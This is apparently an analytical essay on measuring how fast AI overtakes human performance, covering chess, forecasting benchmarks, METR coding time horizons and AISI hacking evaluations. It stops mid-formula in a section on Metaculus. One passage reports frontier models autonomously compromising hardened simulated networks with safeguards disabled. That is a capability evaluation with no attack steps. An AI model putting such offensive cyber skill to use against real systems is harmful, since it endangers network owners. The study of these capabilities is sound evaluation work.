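AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates chess programs' overtaking of people to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above the best human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020, the best program had reached 3558. That gain of 656 points is nearly a third of the distance from a beginner, at about 800, to the highest human rating ever recorded, but the best program's percentile among human players was 100 throughout.

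Percentiles become unreliable near the top of a sample. Among 200 people, the 99th percentile depends on the best two or three. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI to beat the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Measuring how rare an ability is among all living people extends the scale a little. If IQ followed a normal curve that far out, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. When an AI solves a problem that no human has solved, as with the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, the method can give only a lower limit on its ability.

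### One person or a crowd

ForecastBench's human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the benchmark called this a bit unfair to a single AI, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast.

Suppose two people give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts is 0.75, which scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the distance of each forecast from 0.75, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. When forecasts differ, averaging them always improves on the forecasters' average score, and it helps more when they differ more. Taking the median has no such guarantee but usually does well for the same reason.

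In the 2022 contest, averaging the forecasts of the 12 superforecasters raised them from the 84th percentile to the 97th. An AI that matches the superforecasters' median forecast has therefore probably already overtaken the typical superforecaster. However, some AI systems are themselves combinations of several models, including one of the leaders on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

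The same difficulty arises in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which eight teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, which was higher than the average team's score but lower than the teams' combined score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in planning AI experiments, sets its expert level at the best human attempt on each task. Each task had attempts from at least two of the 24 experts. Because this level combines different experts' best attempts, an AI could outscore every expert overall and still fall below it. Adding more experts would also raise the level, even if they were no more skilled.

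### Expertise levels on the capabilities index

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, placed groups of people on the scale behind the ECI. It took each group's benchmark scores from published studies and estimated the group's capability with the statistical fit used for AI models, treating the group as another model.

| Group | Capability | Position among AI models | When the best AI reached it |
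|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | – | Late 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Level with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 (2.81) | Not yet reached |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 | October 2027 (forecast) |

A Skilled Generalist might be someone with a doctorate in a subject other than the one being tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, such people scored 22%, no better than guessing. Experts in the subject being tested scored 70% in one study and 81% in another.

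Most of the groups have only two to four scores. The Top Performer level is based on two people who each scored 90% on a test, a top player at working out where photographs were taken and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for when AI will reach that level. This looks far too narrow, because a third top performer's score could easily change the level.

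The Lab also had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles, because including them made average people come out as more capable than the experts. The fit treats a test as hard if AI models do badly on it, and average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but hard for AI. They had not taken the difficult science tests, which would have lowered their estimated capability. This problem led to the four-axis extension of the index.

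The Lab warns that scoring at the Domain Expert level doesn't mean a model can replace experts at work. Its benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context, judgment under uncertainty and long periods of revision. One reader replied that the level names were misleading, since average people and experts are still employable. That seems right, and the levels are better understood as scores on well-defined technical questions. They are particularly uninformative about foresight, which is largely judgment under uncertainty.

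### Turning scores into dates

The crossing dates in the last column of the table are more robust than the capability numbers because they don't depend on the scale. Two crossing dates also give a rate in calendar time. If AI reaches a novice's level in January 2022 and an expert's in January 2025, it has gone from novice to expert in three years. For forecasting, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found the best models roughly level with the median of the public. AI had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, about two years later.

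A rate of this kind depends on how far apart novices and experts are, as well as on how fast AI improves. In the example, the AI takes two years to go from the 16th to the 84th percentile in skill A, but would need eight years in skill B at the same speed. The reason for a short crossing time may not matter to someone who wants to know when AI will outperform professionals, but a shorter crossing time for coding than for forecasting wouldn't show that coding ability had grown faster.

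Dates also make it possible to express a gap in scores as a lag:

lag in years = gap in score / yearly gain in score

On the Lab's scale, the best AI score rose from 0.55 in late 2022 to 2.54 in spring 2025, a gain of roughly 0.8 units a year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 1.72 units below the Top Performer level. At 0.8 units a year, closing that gap would take about 26 months, which is close to the Lab's own forecast. At 0.55 units a year, the rate in the original Rosetta Stone study, it would take more than three years.

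Lags can be used to compare two skills. For example, AI might have reached the level of a median professional 14 months ago in coding and be 6 months away from reaching it in forecasting, a difference of 20 months. If the difference is larger at the level of the best professionals, AI is improving from the median level to the top level faster in coding.

Measuring the lag between two past dates doesn't require an interval scale, but forecasting a future crossing does. Suppose the best AI scores 20, 40 and 80 in successive years, and experts score 160. AI will reach the experts in one year if its score keeps doubling, but in two years if it keeps rising by 40 points a year, as it did in the most recent year.

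### How long AI took to cross the human range

A series of studies by AI Impacts (2020) applied this method to skills in which AI had already overtaken people.

| Skill | Human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best player | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to best player | More than 30 years (before 1987–2017) |
| English draughts | Beginner to best player | More than 30 years |
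| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to strong professional | About 20 years (1998–2018) |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years (2012–2015) |

The studies are relevant to an old argument about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that human brains are so similar that everyone from the "village idiot" to Einstein falls within a narrow band on the scale of possible minds, which an AI might cross very quickly. AI took decades to cross the human range in board games, which is evidence against this view. But AI Impacts cautions that other skills may be different, and that human variation is weak evidence about machines. Harmful mutations would make some people worse at thinking than others even if it were very hard to improve on the best brain.

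We can't tell from the crossing time alone whether AI crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet because trained and untrained people perform similarly or because image recognition was improving unusually fast. For board games, the crossing time also depends on how much people have practiced. If everyone had trained at Go for years, the worst players would be much better and AI would have crossed the range in less time.

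Several of the dates are debatable. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before any program had a higher rating than the best human. AI Impacts uses the later date because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had no suitable ratings, so she relied partly on a later version of AlphaGo, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

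In StarCraft, the crossing date depends on what counts as a fair game. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in December 2018, but *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) points out that it would compare less well if it were limited to the speed at which a person can give commands. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes complaints that AlphaStar won through speed and accuracy that no human could match. By October 2019, DeepMind's software could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

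The human levels for ImageNet come from very few people. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, the researchers and a few friends, tried the task and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet scored about 85% in 2012, above the median but below the best of the five. The trained level was the higher score of two people who had studied the categories.

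Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it at detecting this eye disease. However, the first and last programs it covers date from 1996 and 2016, twenty years apart. The individual experts were also graded against the pooled opinion of several experts.

The same two crossing dates can result from steady AI improvement or from years of no improvement followed by a jump. Crossing dates also leave out progress above the highest level chosen, such as chess AI's improvement in the 14 years after 2006.

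Human levels change as well. The highest human chess rating rose to 2882 in 2014, and AI Impacts thinks it would probably be lower if players had not learned from chess programs. Anyone measuring programmers or forecasters today has to decide whether to let them use AI. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI to write their code but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. If a new group worked in teams and did better, the crossing date could move later without any change in the AI.

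## How fast coding and offensive cyber skill have grown

Coding and hacking are the easiest of these skills to compare because researchers have measured both by how long tasks take people. METR has the longest record for coding. AISI has produced the main series for hacking, and Lyptus Research has produced a second.

### METR's estimates for coding

In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The long-run estimate was almost unchanged, at 196 days, under Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. METR had not re-tested its oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones.

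Starting the trend later makes growth look much faster. On the new tasks, the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, compared with 6.9 at 131 days and about 17 at 89 days. The starting year therefore affects the growth rate far more than the change of tasks did. METR gives an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but none for the trend since 2024, which covers a shorter period.

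In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, and thought there was a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, but she concluded that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

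On the longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's report of November 20, by Kinniment and colleagues, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week. According to Faisal, the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. If a working week is 40 hours, the frontier reached the top of Cotra's range before the year was over, though on different tasks from those she had in mind. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at Faisal's rate, so that rate fits the growth after late 2025.

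Longer tasks help with saturation, but few people will spend a week on a timed test, so the lengths of most of the longest tasks are probably estimates. METR's report, whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", includes robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. METR also reports a capability index, the MCI, but its unit is arbitrary, so it can't be used to compare coding with hacking.

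In an outside check published nine days after METR's report, ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly change the doubling time. Even so, if the doubling time of 3.6 months is off by up to a tenth in either direction, the true growth could be anywhere from 8 to 13 times a year.

### Tasks that need judgment

The November report also covers work that a computer can't grade. Models designed evaluations but produced nothing that METR's staff found useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse at it than people.

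The evaluation designs have improved. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The two accounts may describe different exercises or standards, and a "borderline" grade is compatible with both accounts.

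The evidence shows that, compared with people, AI is at a lower level in judgment than in coding, but it doesn't show whether judgment is growing more slowly. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be a large or small improvement, because verbal grades only rank performance. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

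Coding involves a good deal of judgment that automatic tests miss. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody would want to maintain it. In separate work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. So the time horizon measures programming that is easier to score automatically than what most programmers do.

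### What happens when researchers delegate real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's report, has some of the best evidence on less tidy work. It covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. The company estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agent finished without human help.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

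These four percentages are enough for a rough estimate of a time horizon. If the typical task length in each group is the geometric mean of the group's limits, the two lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one, so one doubling of length lowered the log-odds by 0.46. The log-odds reach zero, a 50% chance of success, for a task 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours. The same steps give the other horizons.

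| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the length of real OpenAI tasks that agents could complete grew almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, from a much lower starting point. At 80% success, it barely grew. The growth rates differ because success became less sensitive to task length. Each doubling of length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March but by only 0.46 later. On this estimate, agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are less trustworthy because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks about ten times shorter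 than any in the data.

Both rows also depend on what researchers chose to delegate, which OpenAI cautions may have changed. The success rates understate the growth in skill if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and kept the rest for themselves. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily spending on agents, at OpenAI's list prices, also rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400. OpenAI thinks the causes include more activity and a shift to more expensive models.

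Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, treats this as a weakness in core software engineering. The gap is 2.4 in log-odds. If the two kinds of task were equally long, that gap would correspond to between 3.5 and 5 doublings of task length, using the slopes implied by OpenAI's own figures. A single time horizon for coding therefore averages over differences larger than a year of progress.

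### Naam's critique

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. At 80% success, he puts the best model's benchmark horizon for September 1 at 26.7 hours. The central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. The 12-minute estimate for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

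Comparing the best model anywhere with the models that two companies use exaggerates the gap. When Naam compares benchmarks with real work for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still very large. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of explosive AI progress, has ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as a success or failure, so they select tasks without the mess of real work. METR largely agrees. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's work. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, compared with about one and a half for a ratio of 33.

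Part of the gap may arise because the people METR times have never seen the project before. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and thinks its task lengths probably overestimate the time an expert would need. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so if OpenAI's estimates are for people like them, a two-hour task at OpenAI might be much longer on METR's scale. A tenfold difference, like the one between METR's engineers and its contractors, would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to about 3, but that tenfold figure comes from a few maintenance tasks and may be too high for most work.

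One of three objections Naam takes up in an addendum is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. His 26.7 hours comes from converting ECI scores into hours, not from a METR measurement, so any error in the conversion carries over into the ratios. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides separate evidence that the ECI can miss differences in practical skill. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded GPT-6.2 Astra 17 percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on the ECI. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, which supports Naam's broader point that high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work.

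Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but this could explain only part of the gap with the best model anywhere. It wouldn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare models from the same company. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI. Hong's result makes the objection more plausible, since Anthropic's model was the stronger one at real work.

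The remaining objection is that a researcher may ask an agent for something it has no permission to do, or that can't be done at all. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are like this. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With METR's curve and a slope of 0.6, that makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter for the same skill. If 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. This seems the strongest of the three objections to the size of the gap. It explains slow growth much less well, because a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month.

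If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, they would be about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each, but they would grow at the same rate, which is what matters for comparing skills. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But the benchmark trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in those four months, and a change in what researchers delegate could easily hide it. OpenAI's results at 50% success, which cover seven months, don't show the same slowdown. So Naam has a strong case that benchmark horizons are too long for real work, but a much weaker one that they grow too fast.

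### AISI's estimates for hacking

AISI measures hacking skill much as METR measures coding. In each task, a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target system. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, and experts have estimated how long the rest would take. Its series uses the 80% horizon, which is 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each attempt has a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which covers everything the model reads and writes. AISI chose a low limit so that it could compare older and newer models under the same conditions. The limit makes all the models look weaker than they are, and recent ones probably more so, since they benefit most from a higher limit.

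In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or between 4.1 and 5.0 months with any one model left out. The November estimate is well outside that range, though the two estimates may cover different periods, and AISI describes the change as an acceleration. The range does not capture all the uncertainty in the doubling time, because leaving out one model at a time tests only whether the result depends on that model. The tasks and their estimated lengths stay the same, so errors in those would affect every estimate in the range.

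Then two models broke the trend. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth as well when it had no token limit. At the growth rate estimated in February, the horizon would have risen from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to only about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat worse at hacking than the best models, but not by enough to explain the difference.

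Six tasks are too few to show how far above the trend the two models are. A model that could solve only 61% of all possible tasks of this length would still have a 5% chance of solving all six if they were chosen at random. It would be a much weaker attacker than a model that solves 99%, but AISI's tasks might not distinguish the two. AISI doesn't know whether the two results are a single jump or the beginning of a faster trend. But Epoch AI's separate index of hacking benchmarks put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead, which confirms that the jump isn't peculiar to AISI's tasks.

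### Whole networks

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps and the model has to plan and track its progress. It doesn't use these tests to estimate horizons, because it had only two networks when it published the series. Both were small and undefended, and the model started with some access. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first network, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10 attempts.

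On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened against attack, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attackers because nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

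AI first beat the small network in April and was reliably beating the hardened one about eight months later. These crossing dates show that hacking skill kept rising quickly after AISI's shorter tasks had saturated. AISI can't use them to extend the series of doubling times without knowing how long a human expert takes to get through each network, which might well be weeks for the hardest one.

### A slower estimate from Lyptus Research

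Lyptus Research's 2026 study of offensive cyber time horizons applied METR's method to a different collection of hacking tasks, with human times based on the work of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. A rerun with a larger token budget gave a considerably longer horizon, so the measured horizon depends partly on the budget.

Lyptus and AISI agree that growth has been faster in recent years than before. Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months, which means the horizon grows by a factor of 4.3 a year, while AISI estimates 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9. The difference could come from the tasks, the models, or the people who supplied the human times. Lyptus used ten professionals, a small group for a field as varied as security, where someone excellent at attacking websites may be slow at taking apart a compiled program.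 AISI's human times have a similar weakness, since it has only a few measured times for its six longest tasks.

### Has coding grown faster than hacking?

AISI made the fairest available comparison, using METR's software results at the same 80% success rate as its own series and starting from o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The software horizon doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. AISI's doubling time for hacking, 4.7 months, also excludes Mythos Preview, so it should be compared with the 4.2-month figure.

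| Skill and source | Period | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, METR | Since 2019 | 6.4 | 3.6 times |
| Coding, METR | Since 2023 | 4.3 | 6.9 times |
| Coding, METR | Since 2024 | 2.9 | 17 times |
| Coding, METR's data analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 | 7.2 times |
| Hacking, AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
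| Hacking, Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |

The data can't distinguish coding's growth of 7.2 times a year from hacking's 5.9 times. Coding's doubling time of 4.2 months is inside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI gets for hacking by leaving out single models. METR's own uncertainty range for coding since 2023, 3.5 to 5.3 months, includes both doubling times. Even if the difference were real, it wouldn't matter much for a while. Coding would gain about 0.3 doublings a year on hacking, so it would take more than three years to pull ahead by a factor of two, and a person timing the tasks could easily be wrong by that much.

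The difference looks larger in the Lyptus figures, where coding's doubling time is about two thirds of hacking's since 2019 and about half since 2024. But these comparisons combine two organisations' choices of tasks, models and budgets, and METR's figure for the period since 2024 is the least certain of its three. Adding the models that broke AISI's trend would make hacking's growth look faster. Coding is ahead in every pair in the table with matching periods, but these pairs aren't independent evidence because they all use METR's data for coding.

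METR's tasks also include some cybersecurity, which makes the two skills look more alike than they are. If hacking had grown much more slowly than the rest of software work, those tasks would have lowered METR's estimate. AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader skill. Much of hacking is reading and writing code, and success at both skills is easy to check automatically. One would therefore expect them to grow at similar rates, and showing otherwise would take unusually strong evidence.

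A shared unit also allows us to compare levels. METR's first estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was 122 minutes. Horizons at 80% are typically four to six times shorter, so its 80% horizon for software would be roughly 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for hacking. The gap is less than one doubling. Hacking would close it in one and a half to four and a half months at AISI's rate of growth. Even this small gap is doubtful, because the two sets of experts may not have been equally fast and AISI's token limit lowers the hacking figure.

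An extra minute of task length may also add a different amount of difficulty in hacking than in programming. Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, and Sonnet 4.5's hacking horizon of 16 minutes is in the middle of that range. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, part of the fast growth since late 2024 came from that stretch rather than from better models. If they don't, a doubling in hacking took more skill than a doubling in coding over the same range, and hacking may have improved faster than its doubling time suggests. Researchers could find out by fitting Fithian's flexible curve to AISI's results.

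There are also no figures for hacking like OpenAI's on delegated work. AISI doesn't claim to know how its results would apply to real systems that people are defending. The gap between tests and practice could be smaller for hacking than for coding, because an attacker only has to get in, not produce something colleagues will maintain. It could also be larger, because attackers face opponents trying to stop them and programmers usually don't.

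## How fast foresight has grown

Foresight covers at least three skills. The first is forecasting public events, such as elections or inflation, whose outcomes don't depend on the forecast. The second is predicting the results of one's own actions, such as whether changing a setting will fix a mail server. The third, side-effect anticipation, is noticing without a prompt that an action will also do something nobody wanted.

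Skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the others. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The right answer may be yes, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues. That answer is enough for a forecaster, but it doesn't tell a voter whether electing Democrats harms the economy. An agent choosing between actions needs to know what each would cause, as the voter does. To anticipate a side effect, it also has to think to ask about it.

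Forecasting public events is the only foresight skill that has been measured repeatedly across generations of models. The other two skills have only one-off tests, most of them from 2026, which don't form a usable time series. Any growth rate for "foresight" therefore describes only forecasting.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute starts a new round of ForecastBench every two weeks, with 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated sources such as Wikipedia and economic databases. One was whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent than their average over the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

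New models answer new questions, so plain Brier scores would favor models that got easier ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for difficulty, which it measures on market questions by the error of the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the adjusted score for the superforecasters. On the 57 of their market questions with known outcomes, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A system from Cassi, a forecasting company, answered different questions and has an adjusted score of −0.0220. By this measure, it beat the market price by more than the superforecasters did.

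Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute links rounds through the forecasters they have in common. The method treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. Suppose the average scores were these:

| | 2024 questions | 2025 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | – | – |
| Model X | 0.15 | 0.13 | – |
| Model Y | – | 0.11 | 0.14 |
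| Model Z | – | – | 0.12 |

X is 0.03 behind the superforecasters, Y is 0.02 ahead of X, and Z is 0.02 ahead of Y. Adding these gaps puts Z 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although Z and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions.

This assumes that X forecast as well in 2025 as in 2024. But a model's knowledge stops when its training does, so X may well have got worse. If so, the method overestimates both the difficulty of the 2025 questions and Y's skill, and the same error can occur at every later link. The institute limits this error by dropping models from the difficulty estimates a year after their training data ends. Any remaining error would make AI progress look faster than it is.

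### The trend up to July 2026

In 2024, superforecasters ranked first, the median public forecast ranked second, and every AI model ranked below both. By October 2025, the median public forecast had fallen to 22nd. The Forecasting Research Institute gave GPT-4, from March 2023, an adjusted score of 0.131 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101, which closed three fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and the superforecasters. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

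The institute's projections can be used to check whether progress slowed as AI approached the human level. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They projected that AI would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November, with an interval for the overall date from January 2026 to November 2027. AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system overtook them on market questions at the end of June.

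In mid-July, the Forecasting Research Institute declared systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind level with superforecasters, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. This is a weaker standard than the equal scores that the researchers had projected for November. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, which means that a shortfall at least as large as the observed one would be common even if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Still, there is no sign that progress slowed near the human level.

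Eight months earlier, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported results indistinguishable from superforecasters', but its test used rounds whose outcomes were already known, so a web search could have found the answers.

Scores published on different dates can't simply be joined into a longer trend, because the scale can shift between them. In January 2026, the leading AI systems had a score of 0.102, apparently worse than GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October, yet they were only 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The scale had shifted by about 0.004. Dominus found a larger shift on market questions between April and August 2026, when the superforecasters' published Brier Index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. ForecastBench calculates the index by adding the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted score, and that average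 had risen by 37%.

### Is the parity real?

Thirty-nine superforecasters took part only once, on 21 July 2024. For measuring growth, the sample's small size is a bigger problem than its age, which Good Judgment criticises. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge over the market price runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Its width of 0.034 equals about two years of AI progress at 0.016 a year, so the date when AI caught up on market questions would be very uncertain even if we knew the AI scores exactly. The institute planned another superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears to have published no result by early December.

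Another objection is that with so many systems entered, some will do well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports this objection from a survey in which superforecasters explained their predictions about the benchmark. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price they had been shown. He found that 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but about two entries would have done as well by luck alone.

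Dominus argues that judging Cassi and the superforecasters without the correction is fair because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were always the standard of comparison, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was leading on largely the same questions. Luck is a weaker explanation on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in July's preliminary results.

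The most serious dispute is over whether forecasters are copying market prices. Forecasters on the main leaderboard see each market's price from ten days before their forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. The institute's own models had a median Brier Index of 68.1 when they were given the price and 51.5 when they were not, barely above the 50 for an uninformed guess. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

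*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, finds that the information models add beyond the market price stayed close to zero over two years, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." This is legitimate, but it makes the score a poor measure of the forecaster's own judgment. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and re-evaluates the forecast if they differ a lot. In an earlier version, this improved its score by almost 0.01, more than half the gap between it and the superforecasters at the time.

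However, copying market prices probably makes AI progress look slower. Seeing the price helps weak models most, so it improves scores at the start of the trend more than at the end. On market questions, the institute estimated an improvement of 0.015 a year for models that saw the prices and 0.036 a year for models that did not. The second figure is the better estimate of how fast the models' own forecasting improved, though those models also had no access to news.

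Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test much judgment. One such question is whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster could mostly answer from a sports database. It also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did no worse than the market but relied heavily on market trackers, while Good Judgment's superforecasters had beaten the market on such decisions. Interest rates are one narrow subject, but an AI that follows the market will be wrong whenever the market is, which is when independent foresight would be most valuable.

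### Metaculus's professional forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Each season, professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions as AI systems ("bots"), and Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see.

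For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

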